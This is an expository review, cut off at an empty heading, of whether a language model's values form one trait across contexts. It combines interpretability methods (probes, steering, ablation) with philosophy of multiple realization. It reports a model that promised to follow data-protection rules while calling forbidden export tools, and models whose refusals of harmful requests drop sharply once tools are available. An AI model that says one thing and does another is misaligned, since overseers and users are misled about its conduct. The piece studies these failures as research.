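# Testing from internal representations whether a language model's value is one trait across contexts

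## What it means for a model's value to be one trait

A language model's values are its tendencies to favor some outcomes or kinds of conduct over others. For example, a model may tend to refuse harmful requests, or to stay honest when flattery would please the user more. Researchers usually infer these tendencies from behavior. *Agent-ValueBench* (Dong, Feng and colleagues, 2026) defines values as "trans-situational priorities", which implies that the same priority is at work from one situation to the next. Interpretability research, which studies the numbers a model computes while producing an answer, offers ways to test that claim.

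In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) describe a case where it looks doubtful that a model's value is one trait across contexts. They gave language models mock tools for querying and exporting data, then asked for actions that the rules of the setting forbid. In a pharmaceutical scenario, one model replied "I understand your request but I must follow data protection protocols" but, in the same interaction, called the functions for querying clinical data and exporting a regulatory document with forbidden parameters. In *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models*, Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues (2026) found that Meta's Llama-3.1-8B refused about 94% of harmful requests in chat, but under 10% of the same requests once it had the relevant tools and an instruction to use them.

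Two explanations fit these facts. A single internal feature may govern refusal everywhere but affect the output less when tools are present. Or the model may have one process that produces refusals in chat and another, less reliable one that produces them with tools. Behavior alone does not show which explanation is right. Matching refusal rates would not have shown it either, because separate processes can produce the same behavior, a possibility philosophers call multiple realizability.

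*Personas Are Not People* (2026), which draws on personality psychologists' work on a similar problem in people, treats behavior as a sum, $Y = \tau + s(X) + \varepsilon$, where $\tau$ is a stable level, $s(X)$ varies with the circumstances $X$, and $\varepsilon$ is random error. On this account, a trait can coexist with a lot of variation as long as $\tau$ persists. *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents* (2026) uses related criteria to pick out 79 behavioral features of AI agents, each of which has to be stable within a task, carry over between tasks and distinguish models from one another. These quantities all come from behavior, so a researcher could get the same $\tau$ for a model whose refusals have one internal source and a model whose refusals have five. *From Representations to Behaviors* (2026) adds an internal requirement. It identifies the "person" in a model with a representation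 that trait-relevant text activates, and it requires that intervening on this representation shift the model's responses toward the trait while keeping them coherent.

### Activations and directions

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model has a series of processing steps between input and output, called *layers*, and each layer computes a long list of numbers for every token, called an *activation*. A model with 32 layers that reads ten tokens produces at least 320 activations, and anyone with access to the model's weights can record them.

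The layers pass information through the *residual stream*, a running sum. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of these methods, describes how each layer of a transformer (the standard architecture) reads the current sum, computes a change and adds it back. If one entry in the list is 2.0 and the layer's two blocks add 0.3 and −0.1, the next layer reads 2.2. Later layers can therefore still read what an early layer added, unless something cancels it.

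An activation with thousands of entries is a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. A *direction* is a line in that space along which some property varies, such as the harmfulness of a request. The linear representation hypothesis is that concepts in general are represented as directions. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) cites support for it from experiments that intervene on models. Most of the tests below depend on this hypothesis, which is still unproven.

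*Difference in means* is the simplest way to find a direction. The researcher averages the activations for a set of harmful requests, averages those for a set of harmless ones, and subtracts the second average from the first. In a toy model with two numbers per activation, averages of (3, 1) and (1, 1) give the direction (2, 0), so the two classes differ, on average, only in the first number.

A *linear probe* predicts a known label or score from a weighted sum of an activation's entries plus a constant, $\hat{y} = w \cdot x + b$. The fitted weights $w$ give a direction. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) used the choices Google's Gemma-3-27B made between pairs of tasks to estimate how strongly it preferred each one. They then fitted a probe on 4,000 tasks to predict these preferences. On held-out tasks, its predictions correlated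 with the measured preferences at about 0.87.

For yes-or-no labels, researchers usually report *AUROC*, the chance that a probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gives 1. At 0.8, a harmful request scores higher than a harmless one in four out of five random pairs. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so shifting them all equally does not change it. This is useful when testing a probe in a new context, where a page of tool descriptions in the prompt might raise every score. However, the old cutoff between "harmful" and "harmless" may no longer work, even if AUROC is high.

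A probe can also score well by memorizing which words go with which label, without finding a concept. Researchers check for this with control tasks, in which they assign labels to words at random and measure how well the probe predicts them.

A probe only reads activations, but three other methods change them. *Steering* adds a direction to the activations while the model runs. Gilg and colleagues added their preference direction to the tokens of one task and subtracted it from the tokens of a rival task. As they raised the strength from −6% to +6% of the average activation's length, Gemma-3-27B went from choosing the first of these tasks in about 1% of answers to choosing it in about 99%. A random direction of the same size had no effect.

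In *ablation*, researchers remove part of a model's internal computation and check how its behavior changes. To remove a direction $r$ of length one from an activation $x$, they compute $x - (x \cdot r)\,r$, which turns (3, 4) into (0, 4) when $r$ is (1, 0). They also ablate single neurons or larger components by setting their output to zero or to its average. If a model stops refusing after the ablation, its refusals depended on what the researchers removed, or at least on something else that the removal disrupted.

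*Activation patching* replaces activations in one run with those recorded in another. Zhang and colleagues illustrate it with an experiment on factual recall. Adding noise to the words "Space Needle" makes a model much less likely to supply "Seattle". They then copy activations back from a run without the noise, one location at a time, to find which locations restore the answer. They rate the causal evidence from patching and ablation as strong and the evidence from probing as weak, but warn that interventions are resource-intensive and can produce artifacts.

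### Shared information, shared direction, shared cause

The claim that a value is "the same" in two contexts can mean at least three things, some stronger than others.

*Shared information* is the least demanding sense of "one trait". It holds when a probe fitted in one context predicts the property in another. For Llama-3.1-8B, Rodríguez and colleagues found that a harm direction fitted on chat requests reached an AUROC of 0.81 on the tool versions of those requests, and that a direction fitted on the tool versions reached 0.92 on chat, so the model's representations carried information about which requests were harmful in both contexts.

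*Shared direction* requires that directions estimated separately in the two contexts point nearly the same way. The usual measure is cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. Estimates from a limited set of examples vary, so even a shared direction would score below 1. One way to find the highest similarity to expect is to split the examples from one context in half and estimate the direction from each half. For Llama-3.1-8B, the similarity was 0.99 between two such estimates but only 0.22 between the chat and tool directions, an angle of about 77 degrees.

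So this model passes the first test and fails the second. Both results can hold because, at a cosine of 0.22, the chat direction still captures about a fifth of the distance between the average harmful and average harmless activations in the tool setting. That can be enough to rank most pairs correctly if the activations vary little along that direction.

*Shared cause* holds when intervening on the same internal feature changes the value-relevant behavior in both contexts. Steering, ablation and patching can provide evidence of it if the researcher intervenes on the same feature in both contexts and measures behavior in each. In a clear example from grammar, *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) reports that interventions trained on a construction in one language, such as subject–verb agreement in English, also work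 in other languages, consistently better than controls. For preferences, Gilg and colleagues found that steering along the direction they had fitted on the default assistant changed choices under all six other personas they tried.

The neuron experiment by Rodríguez and colleagues comes close to testing for a shared cause. They identified the late-layer neurons that contributed relatively more to the harm signal in chat and those that contributed relatively more in tool use, then ablated each set. In all seven models with a conventional architecture, ablating a context's own neurons affected its harm signal more than ablating the other context's neurons did. This is good evidence that the two contexts use partly separate mechanisms. However, the researchers measured only the harm signal inside the model, not whether the model then refused.

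Results from other studies support ranking the three claims from weakest to strongest. *Single-Position Intervention Fails* (2026) studied how models pick up a task from examples in the prompt, and found a probe that identified the task with 100% accuracy at places where intervening on a single position transferred the task 0% of the time. *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) compared different models rather than contexts within one model. Three pairs of text-generating models had detectably similar representations, but moving activations from one model to the other changed the generated text for only one pair. *Language Unalignability* (2026) measures this discrepancy as probe accuracy above chance minus the normalized effect of an intervention, each on a scale from 0 to 1. A large positive result means that a researcher can read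 the property from the activations but cannot use it to change the output.

A failed intervention doesn't necessarily rule out a shared cause. In the study of prompt examples, interventions on single positions failed because the cause was spread across many positions, and transfer appeared when the researchers intervened on nearly all of them together. Successful steering is also limited evidence, since it shows only that a model responds when its activations are shifted along a direction. Ablation tests more directly whether the model ordinarily relies on that direction. A strong case for a shared cause would include both steering and ablation.

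### Knowledge of values, and the other "value"

A model can represent an act as harmful without being disposed against it, much as a historian of dueling can know the code of honor without living by it. Gilg and colleagues illustrate the distinction with ice cream, which a model may represent as cold (a description) or as good (an evaluation).

A model can represent a request as harmful and still comply with it. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examined harmful requests that three chat models had accepted. At the last token of the request, the activations mostly resembled those of harmful requests that the models had refused. At the end of the full prompt, after the formatting tokens that follow the request, they resembled those of harmless requests that the models had accepted.

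A harm probe that transfers from chat to tool use therefore shows that knowledge of harm is available in both, but the disposition to act on that knowledge may still differ. The token at which activations are taken also matters. Rodríguez and colleagues took theirs just before the first token of the reply, and there the harm and refusal directions nearly coincided in every case where they could estimate both. A "harm" direction from that position may therefore have a large refusal component.

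One way to tell an evaluation from a description is to change what the model prefers and see whether the probe's reading changes too. Gilg and colleagues' probe scored benign tasks above harmful ones under the default assistant, and below them under an evil persona. A probe they fitted to a separate text-encoding model, which represents the content of the conversation, scored the benign tasks higher under both.

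The word "value" also has a technical sense in reinforcement learning, where systems learn from reward. A value function estimates the future reward to expect from the current state. In *The Value Axis*, Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey (2026) look for a similar internal estimate in the model Qwen3-8B, of whether the current approach will succeed. They built conversations in which an assistant guesses a hidden rule, such as "include a dash", from feedback of +1 or −1. They then subtracted the average activations before the assistant met the rule from the average activations afterward. On unseen rules, the resulting direction separated activations before and after the rule was met with an AUROC above 0.95. Steering upward along this direction made the model backtrack less on mathematics problems, and steering downward made it backtrack more.

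That direction represents confidence, which is different from favoring an outcome. Jiang and colleagues also strengthened the confidence direction on one of the options listed in a user's prompt, and the model did not choose that option more often. The preference direction in Gemma-3-27B passes nearly the same test, although the comparison is not strict because the models differ. Confidence and preference are not wholly independent, however. After Jiang and colleagues trained copies of Qwen3-8B to prefer particular words, the confidence direction was strongest on the preferred word in 36% of trials, up from 21%.

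### Languages, formats, personas and tools

Researchers compare a few kinds of context, one of which is language. *Same Values, Different Languages?* (2026) tested four models in six languages on Chinese social values and found that the models' preferences shifted with the language of the question. Yet steering directions derived from Chinese text also improved steering toward those values in the other five languages. The behavior varied, but the internal means of steering it seems to have carried over, which is the reverse of the worry that matching behavior may have different causes.

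The answer format may also affect which values a model expresses. Dong and colleagues gave four models matched items, once as multiple-choice questions and once as tasks to carry out in a simulated environment, and got clearly different value profiles from the same model. They changed the format and the access to tools together, so we can't attribute the difference to either one. Rodríguez and colleagues make these changes in smaller steps. In one of their conditions, the model can see the tools but is told to answer in prose.

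Personas range from a one-line instruction to play a character to a character that developers train into the weights. Milder framings belong in the same category. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) compared settings such as a Reddit post, a news item and a video blog, and used automatic classifiers to score the traits expressed in the text. For five traits, including anger and agreeableness, differences between models accounted for 46–69% of the variation in average scores. For five others, including fear and openness, context accounted for 43–72%. The paper leaves open whether this split reflects the models or the classifiers' calibration. If the split is real, knowing whether one trait holds across contexts will not tell us whether another does, even in the same model.

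## Why the same behavior can have different internal causes

In the mid-twentieth century, some philosophers held that every psychological state is a brain state, much as temperature is the average energy of moving molecules. Putnam argued against this theory in *The Nature of Mental States* (1967). If pain is a brain state, some physical and chemical state must occur in every animal in pain, whether mammal, reptile or octopus, and never in a creature that cannot feel pain. The theory makes the same claim about every other psychological state, so one counterexample would refute it. Mammals and octopuses both get hungry, and Putnam thought it overwhelmingly probable that hunger, or some other state they share, has a different physical basis in each. He granted that he could be wrong. The eyes of octopuses and mammals have nearly the same structure even though they evolved from different kinds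 of cells, so evolution might have produced a single mechanism for pain as well.

Putnam proposed that pain is a functional state, defined by its relations to sensory inputs, behavior and other states. He described these relations as a table that gives the probability of each next state and each output for every combination of state and input. Two systems made of different parts can follow the same table. Putnam therefore argued that similar behavior gives an observer some reason to expect similar functional organization, but much less reason to expect similar physical details.

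In *Special Sciences*, Fodor (1974) extended the argument to every science above physics. His main example is Gresham's law, the economic claim that bad money drives out good. If the law is true, it covers payments made with wampum, dollar bills or signed checks, which have nothing interesting in common as physical events. A physical description that covered them all would be "wildly disjunctive", a long list joined by "or". The law can still be true, because it concerns what these events have in common as payments.

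Putnam compared species, whereas a language model that refuses requests in chat and in tool use is a single system. Fodor's argument also applies to single systems. He thought it entirely possible that one nervous system reaches the same psychological end by many neurological means, and that different structures serve the same function at different times. He also argued that an exception to a psychological law can occur when the state's *realizer*, the physical state that underlies it on that occasion, lacks the usual effect. A model that detects harm by several routes would then usually refuse harmful requests, but would fail to refuse whenever the route in use did not lead to a refusal. Fodor would keep the general law despite such exceptions, because economists who defined a separate kind of money for every material might get laws without exceptions but would have no general laws left.

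### Jade and corkscrews

Kim (1992), in *Multiple Realization and the Metaphysics of Reduction*, did not dispute that different physical states can realize the same psychological state, but he concluded that a psychological kind with several realizers divides into as many kinds as it has realizers. He compared pain to jade, which is two minerals with different molecular structures, jadeite and nephrite. Suppose people have examined millions of pieces of jade and found every one green, then discover that all the pieces were jadeite. They have excellent evidence that jadeite is green but none about nephrite, so they can no longer treat "jade is green" as well confirmed. Kim thought the same applies to psychology. If researchers establish in humans that sharp pains at random intervals cause anxiety, they should not expect the same of Martians with differently wired brains.

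Kim mentions in passing that one system might use different mechanisms for the same function, and that the basis of a state might change within one individual. His argument therefore applies to a trait whose mechanism varies with context. If a model refuses through one mechanism in chat and another in tool use, a thousand refusals in chat don't support a conclusion about refusals in tool use, just as a thousand samples of jadeite don't support a conclusion about nephrite, the other mineral called jade.

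Kim anticipated the objection that anyone can split a class in two by describing it differently. Emeralds, for example, can be divided into African and non-African, but the color of African emeralds is still evidence about the color of the rest. Kim replied that the two groups of emeralds are alike in the respects that matter, while jadeite and nephrite are not. So listing "refusal in chat" and "refusal with tools" separately proves nothing, because their mechanisms have to differ enough that evidence about one doesn't count as evidence about the other.

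Polger and Shapiro, in *The Multiple Realization Book* (2016), try to say how much difference is enough. Two things realize the same kind in different ways if

- one scientific classification puts them in the same kind;
- another classification puts them in different kinds;
- the factors that separate them in the second classification are among those that unite them in the first;
- the difference between them is distinct from the ordinary variation among members of the kind.

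*The Multiple Realization Book* counts a waiter's corkscrew and a double-lever corkscrew as different realizations. But two waiter's corkscrews whose handles differ in color fail the third condition, because color has nothing to do with pulling corks. If one handle is slightly longer than the other, the difference is relevant, but it is ordinary variation, so the pair fails the fourth condition.

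Real cases of multiple realization may be rarer than philosophers have assumed. Polger and Shapiro, in *Multiple Realizability and Evidence*, report that a supposed example often fails on inspection, either because the two systems do not share the psychological state or because their mechanisms differ only in the ways individuals do. The most impressive example of brain plasticity in *The Multiple Realization Book* comes from experiments that rewired ferrets' brains so that the area that normally handles hearing processed vision instead. The book rejects even this example, arguing that the rewired tissue does not process vision in a relevantly different way. The philosopher Kenneth Aizawa objected that this was an unpromising case to pick. He would expect evolution to have favored ways of getting a constant result from changing parts, since the reflex that steadies the eyes when the head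 moves, for example, has to keep working as a child's head grows. Polger and Shapiro answered that the whole point of multiple realization is to pose an obstacle to explaining psychology in terms of the brain, and that, as far as they knew, nobody had thought this sort of adjustment posed one.

Their conditions are useful for checking claims about language models. In Llama-3.1-8B, the angle between the separate harm directions for chat and tool use is far larger than sampling error would produce. It is less certain that this difference is relevant to refusing, since part of it may come from incidental differences between the examples in each context. The model also refused far less often with tools than in chat, so a skeptic could deny that the two contexts contain the same trait. A clearer example of multiple realization would have equal refusal rates produced by separate mechanisms, and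 nobody would notice such a case from behavior alone.

The general argument cannot show that any particular model produces the same behavior from different internal causes. Metaphysicians have mostly debated whether multiple realization is possible, because the mere possibility of two physical realizers is enough to block an identity between a psychological kind and a physical one, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability* explains. Finding out whether a given model's honesty has one cause or two requires measurements.

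### Two accounts of a trait

Even if we find two mechanisms, philosophers could still disagree about whether the model has one trait or two, because they disagree about what a trait is. Their debate is mostly about belief and desire, but it applies easily to values, since a tendency to favor some outcomes over others is much like a standing desire.

On a *dispositional* account, to have a trait is to be disposed to act in certain ways across a range of actual and possible circumstances. *AI Wellbeing* (Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) surveys several such accounts. On Robert Stalnaker's, to desire something is to be disposed to act in ways that would tend to bring it about if one's beliefs were true. Eric Schwitzgebel's account of belief, as the paper describes it, includes dispositions to act, to enter other mental states, and to have conscious experiences, and a being with only some of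 these is a borderline believer. If values work the same way, a model that refuses harm in chat but seldom does so with tools is at most a borderline case of harm aversion, and there would be no further fact about whether it is "really" averse.

The best argument for this account is that it fits what people use trait words for. A neurologist might find that a bookkeeper who has been scrupulously honest at work and at home for forty years relies on different brain circuits in the two places. Her friends would find this curious, but they would still call her honest, because they use the word to say what others can trust her to do. Fodor's point about money supports them: a generalization can be true even if the events it covers share no interesting physical property.

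For a dispositionalist, an internal test is mostly indirect evidence. Finding two mechanisms gives us reason to suspect that the model's behavior will diverge in some untested circumstance. If its behavior would never diverge, the model has one trait. On an account like Schwitzgebel's, though, an internal test can sometimes bear on the trait directly. Suppose a model refuses in one format after registering that a request is harmful, and in another because of a forbidden keyword. It may have different cognitive dispositions in the two formats even if its answers are always the same.

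On a *representational* or causal account, the inner cause is part of the trait. Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, attribute a view of this kind to Fodor and Fred Dretske, on which a system believes something only if it has an internal state that represents it and plays the right causal role. The psychologist Denny Borsboom has defended a similar realism about latent variables, the unobserved quantities, such as extraversion, that psychologists infer from test answers. He holds that a test measures extraversion only if extraversion exists and differences in it cause differences in the answers.

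Saying that a model refuses harmful requests because it is disposed to refuse them adds little to the observation that it refuses them. A common cause would explain why refusals in several languages and formats occur together, and it would give some reason to expect a refusal in an untested format. Two systems can also behave the same even when their internal states differ. Putnam imagines two animals with all their motor nerves cut, one of which has also lost its pain fibers. Neither can do anything, so their behavior is the same, but only one can feel pain. He makes the same point with two people, one who suppresses every sign of pain out of some strong compulsion and another whose pain fibers no longer work.

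A dispositionalist can reply that the two people's dispositions do differ, because the person in pain would cry out if the compulsion were removed. But that reply relies on what the person would do after an internal change, so a dispositionalist who gives it also has to consider what is going on inside the person.

If the causal account is right, an internal test is direct evidence about the trait and can outweigh behavioral evidence. For example, if a model's honesty in chat and its honesty in tool use had separate causes, they would be two traits, even though both are called honesty.

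The inner cause Fodor required is a representation, and one representation can be physically realized in many ways, just as the same network can run on two brands of chip. His requirement is therefore compatible with his argument that psychological states need no common physical basis. A test on a language model also has to be done at the right level, because different directions in chat and tool use might still amount to one representation if the later layers respond to both in the same way.

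Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, argue that similarity between models' internal structures does not settle what those structures represent, which also depends on how the rest of the system uses them. They draw on what Fodor called the disjunction problem. If a horse in poor light triggers the same activation as a dog, something other than the trigger must determine that the activation represents "dog" and not "dog or badly lit horse". Similarly, a feature that is active for harmful requests in two formats may represent harm, or it may represent a mixture of topics that happened to come up when developers trained the model to refuse. A probe that transfers between the formats cannot distinguish these possibilities, but tracing how the model uses the feature comes closer to doing so.

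### Two models with the same answers

A toy example shows how models can agree on every test and still differ inside. Let $h$, a number from 0 to 1, be how harmful a request is. Let $p$ be 1 if the prompt contains ordinary prose and 0 otherwise, and let $j$ be 1 if it contains JSON, a structured format that programs use to exchange data, and 0 otherwise. Model A has a single harm feature, equal to $h$. Model B has one feature for harm in prose and one for harm in JSON, and adds them:

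$$s_A = h \qquad\qquad s_B = hp + hj = h(p + j)$$

Each model refuses when its score is above 0.5. Researchers test both models on a thousand prompts, half in prose and half in JSON. Every prompt has exactly one format, so $p + j = 1$ and the two scores are equal, so the models refuse exactly the same requests.

| Prompt | $h$ | Score in A | Score in B | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tested: prose | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | Both refuse |
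| Tested: JSON | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | Both comply |
| Untested: spreadsheet | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | Only A refuses |
| Untested: prose and JSON together | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.6 | Only B refuses |

The spreadsheet contains neither prose nor JSON, so both of B's features stay at zero and B complies with a seriously harmful request. The mixed prompt activates both features, so B counts the harm twice and refuses a request that A allows.

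Ten thousand more prompts in prose or JSON would not reveal any of this, because the two formulas give the same number for every value of $h$ as long as $p + j = 1$. Yet the same test results support different predictions for the two models. In A, each result is evidence about the one feature that also determines the model's behavior on a spreadsheet. In B, the prose results are evidence about one feature and the JSON results about another, and a spreadsheet engages neither.

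Testing requests in spreadsheets would also distinguish B from A, but people can put requests in too many formats to test them all. Ablation distinguishes the models without new prompts. Removing A's feature stops its refusals in both prose and JSON, while removing B's prose feature stops its refusals in prose but not in JSON. This result also suggests testing prompts that use neither format or both. Results from real networks are seldom this clear, and more than one internal explanation may fit them.

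A third model, C, has one feature for harm in prompts that contain prose and another for harm in all other prompts. Its score is $hp + h(1 - p)$, which is always $h$. C therefore gives the same answer as A to every possible prompt, so no behavioral test could separate them, though ablation could. A and C have the same trait on a purely behavioral version of the dispositional account, but on the causal account C has two traits that together cover every prompt. Model B is less reliable than A on either account. Fodor could treat B's failure on the spreadsheet as an exception to a useful generalization, while Kim would want one generalization for each feature.

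Even someone who thinks that A and C share a trait may need to tell them apart. Suppose a developer trains both models further on prose examples, and the training weakens whichever feature those examples engage. A will start to comply with harmful requests in every format, while C will comply in prose but still refuse in JSON and spreadsheets. If a disposition includes how a system responds to further training, A and C never had the same dispositions. Putnam's case against behaviorism concerned ordinary stimuli and left out what an organism would do after brain surgery. Further training is more like brain surgery than like a new prompt.

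### Unstable outputs in language models

A and C behave identically for different reasons. Philosophers writing about language models have worried more about the reverse, where a single system behaves differently after small changes in wording. Goldstein and Levinstein call this instability potentially the most serious threat to the idea that language models have beliefs and desires. If a slight rephrasing makes a model act quite differently, it is hard to see its outputs as steps toward one goal. They sketch two replies to this problem.

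When a model seems to have different goals in different sessions, one explanation is that each session creates a separate agent. On this view, an instance of GPT-4 playing chess has the goal of winning and no interest in poetry, even if another instance was writing poems the day before. Each agent can then have a value, but that value is no longer one trait across contexts. If an internal test showed that a single feature drives the choices in both sessions, there would be less reason to call them separate agents.

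The other reply is that the different outputs have a hidden common cause, a stable goal such as pleasing the user, and that the model does not always say what it believes. Almost any answer can look like an attempt to please someone, so outputs alone can hardly refute this idea. Examining the model's internal representations makes it easier to test. If the reply is right, the feature for the goal should be active in sessions whose outputs differ, and removing it should change the behavior in all of them.

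Goldstein and Levinstein also call for more behavioral research, particularly on how a model's strategy in games changes with the prompt. They cite experiments with the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide a sum and the other accepts or rejects the offer. An early version of ChatGPT offered more after playing the responder, while the version based on GPT-4 did not change its offer. They treat such results as suggestive but not decisive evidence that models can plan around other players. The results, which come from systems now several generations old, also show that a model's choice can depend on what it did earlier in the conversation, and that this varies between models.

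They are more confident that language models have internal representations. Their main example is Othello-GPT, a network trained only on move lists from the board game Othello. Probes on its activations identified whether each square was black, white or empty with an error rate of 1.7%. But a probe might compute the board from a record of the moves in the activations, even if the network never does. Fodor requires a representation to have effects, so researchers also have to edit the activation for a square and check that the network's next moves change to match.

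Goldstein and Levinstein ask whether internal representations can count as beliefs if they do not stably guide behavior from one prompt to another, and they leave the question open. A harm feature that controls refusals in chat but has little influence when the model uses tools is the kind of state they have in mind. They think representationalists are better placed to make progress than philosophers who rely on behavior, because researchers can inspect everything inside a language model but not everything inside a person. Only people who have the model's weights have this advantage.

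In some systems, the cause of a behavior can also be found outside the model's activations. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini discuss *language agents*, which combine a language model with files that record the agent's observations, goals and plans in ordinary sentences. In a simulated town called Smallville, one agent's initial description included the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party. The agent then invited every resident and asked what activities they would like. A sentence in a text file was the common cause of all those conversations, and the matching ablation would be to delete it. A researcher who compared activations from two of the conversations without reading the file could miss what connected them.

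## Probes trained in one context and tested in another

The cheapest way to look inside a model for a common trait is to fit a probe in one context and test it in another. This takes only labels and recorded activations, and nobody has to intervene on the model. With two contexts, A and B, researchers

1. collect examples in both and label them, either with a category (harmful or harmless) or with a number (how much the model prefers a task);
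2. run the model on each example and record the activation at a chosen layer and token;
3. fit $\hat{y} = w \cdot x + b$ to the examples from A;
4. freeze $w$ and $b$, so that nothing from B can affect them;
5. score B's activations with the frozen probe and compare the scores with B's labels;
6. repeat with A and B swapped, or with every ordered pair if there are more contexts.

The measure in step 5 is usually AUROC for categories and Pearson's correlation, $r$, for numbers. Neither changes if every score rises by the same amount. The results go into a table with a row for each training context and a column for each test context. The diagonal cells show each probe's results on new examples from its own context, and the other cells show how well the probes transfer.

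A probe's score in a new context is hard to interpret without a comparison. Suppose a probe for harmful requests reaches an AUROC of 0.95 in chat, where researchers trained it, and 0.70 when the model uses tools. If a probe trained on tool-use examples reaches only 0.72 there, the chat probe does nearly as well as a linear probe can in that context, and little of the drop from 0.95 comes from poor transfer. Researchers therefore treat the score of a probe trained in the new context as the ceiling for transfer. The ceiling is approximate, because a probe trained on a few noisy examples from the new context can do worse than a good probe from the original one.

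A probe may also transfer just because similar words appear in both contexts. To check, researchers fit a second probe, with the same labels, to the output of a separate text encoder. If the second probe does equally well, the content of the text is enough to explain the result. Researchers can also test the probe on topics absent from training. If a model likes mathematics, a probe that merely detects mathematics will predict the model's preferences well when mathematics is among the topics, but it won't predict which poems the model prefers.

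If a model prefers the same tasks in contexts A and B, a probe trained in A that ignores the change of context will seem to transfer perfectly to B. Researchers therefore compare the probe's performance in B with how well the model's preferences in A predict its preferences in B.

Labels can also cause problems, especially when a language model assigns them. Jao and Lampinen (2026), in *Value Probes*, recommend fitting a probe to the opening prompt alone, before the assistant has replied. If this probe predicts how the assistant will be labeled, the prompt already contains information about the label. They also recommend testing on new scenarios and running a control task with the labels shuffled across scenarios.

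### Preferences across seven personas

Gilg and colleagues applied this procedure to preferences between tasks. They drew 6,000 tasks from five public collections, which include real requests to ChatGPT, competition mathematics and harmful requests. They used 4,000 tasks to fit the probe, 1,000 to tune it and 1,000 to test it. To measure preferences, they showed the model two tasks at a time and told it to choose one and complete it. From these choices they estimated a utility $\mu$ for each task, using the formula

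$$P(\text{A over B}) = \Phi(\mu_A - \mu_B)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Two tasks with equal utilities each get chosen half the time, and a task whose utility is higher by 1 gets chosen about 84% of the time. An earlier report from the same project, *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like*, repeated the measurement three times and got utilities that correlated with the original ones at 0.94. There was, then, a stable quantity for a probe to predict.

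The researchers recorded the model's activations for the probe while the model read a single task, with no alternative to compare it to. On held-out tasks, the correlation was about 0.95 for Qwen-3.5-122B, a larger model from Alibaba, and 0.87 for Gemma-3-27B. A probe on a text encoder did worse for both models, and the gap grew when the researchers trained on thirteen topics and tested on a fourteenth. In the earlier report, which used a smaller encoder, the correlation on held-out topics was 0.82 for Gemma's own activations and 0.35 for the encoder.

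Gilg and colleagues removed the probe's direction from Gemma's activations, fitted a new probe to what was left, and repeated this several times. The new probes predicted utilities on topics from the training set almost as well as the original, but they did badly on held-out topics. Without the held-out topics, several directions would have seemed about equally good.

To check that the probe measures evaluation and not just description, the researchers also kept the tasks fixed and changed the preferences. They used prompts such as "You hate cheese" with mathematics problems that mention cheese. Changes in the probe's scores correlated at 0.86 with changes in the model's choices, and at 0.88 when the prompt paired a feeling about cheese with the opposite feeling about mathematics. In a finer test, they changed one sentence of a ten-sentence biography so that the character loved or hated a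 particular subject. Among 50 tasks, the one on that subject had the largest change in probe score in 36 of 40 comparisons on Gemma and 26 of 28 on Qwen.

The most striking change occurred under the "evil" persona, a character named Damien Kross who takes pleasure in cruelty. The researchers paired about 500 harmful requests with benign rewrites and compared the probe's average scores for the two groups. Harmful requests scored 4.52 lower than benign ones for Gemma's default assistant, but 1.15 higher under the evil persona.

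The flip appeared only in Gemma, and only when the researchers read the probe at the end of a reply they had written for the assistant in advance. In Gemma at the end of the user's message, and in Qwen at both positions, the gap shrank toward zero but did not change sign. At the end of the user's message, the encoder separated harmful requests from benign ones better than the preference probe did. The preference probe stands out for how much its scores change with the persona.

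The full table of transfer results covers Gemma's default assistant and six prompted personas: the evil one, a mathematician, a power-seeking strategist, a contrarian, a slacker, and Aura, an AI that believes it has subjective experience. The researchers measured fifteen candidates and chose a set with different preferences, because transfer among seven similar characters would have shown little.

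The probe fitted on the Assistant correlated at only $r = +0.243$ with the evil persona's preferences. This is weak as a prediction, accounting for about 6% of the variation. It is informative because the evil persona's preferences correlate at −0.146 with the Assistant's. Suppose the probe had responded only to the content of each task and ignored the persona. Its scores would then have been the same under both, and would still have correlated at about 0.87 with the Assistant's preferences. If its errors had nothing to do with the evil persona's preferences, its correlation with them would have been about

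$$0.87 \times (-0.146) \approx -0.13.$$

The observed correlation has the opposite sign. With 1,000 test tasks, sampling error in a correlation is about 0.03, far too small to explain the difference. The evil prompt also couldn't have caused it by raising or lowering every score by the same amount. The persona must have changed some tasks' activations relative to others along the probe's direction, in a way that partly matched its new preferences, even though the researchers had fitted that direction without any persona prompt.

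In all 42 ordered pairs of different personas, the probe trained on one persona also predicted the other persona's preferences better than the first persona's preferences did. The transfer correlation averaged about 0.44, but it varied a lot and often depended on the direction of transfer. Between the evil persona and the mathematician, for example, the correlations in the two directions differed by 0.45. Probes that predicted their own persona's preferences well did not necessarily transfer well. The slacker's probe was the best on its own persona and the worst on others, while the contrarian's was the worst on its own persona and transferred best.

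The probes were also strongly biased toward the persona that supplied their training data, and they captured some of the change in preferences between personas but missed much of it. Across the 30 persona pairs that exclude the Assistant, a transferred probe's predictions had an average correlation of 0.67 with the training persona's preferences and only 0.43 with those of the persona it was supposed to predict.

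The seven sets of probe weights also pointed in quite different directions, with an average cosine similarity of 0.09. Gilg and colleagues warn against inferring that the underlying features differ. If two entries of an activation always rise and fall together, two probes can make the same predictions with all their weight on different entries, even though their weights are at right angles. Still, the differences in direction are unlikely to be just noise from refitting. Refits of the Assistant's probe that each left out one of the five task collections kept a cosine similarity above 0.7 to the original, although they shared most of its training data. *Personas Seem to Shape How Models Represent Behaviours* likewise reports that directions for traits such as assertiveness change with the active persona.

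### How much the personas share

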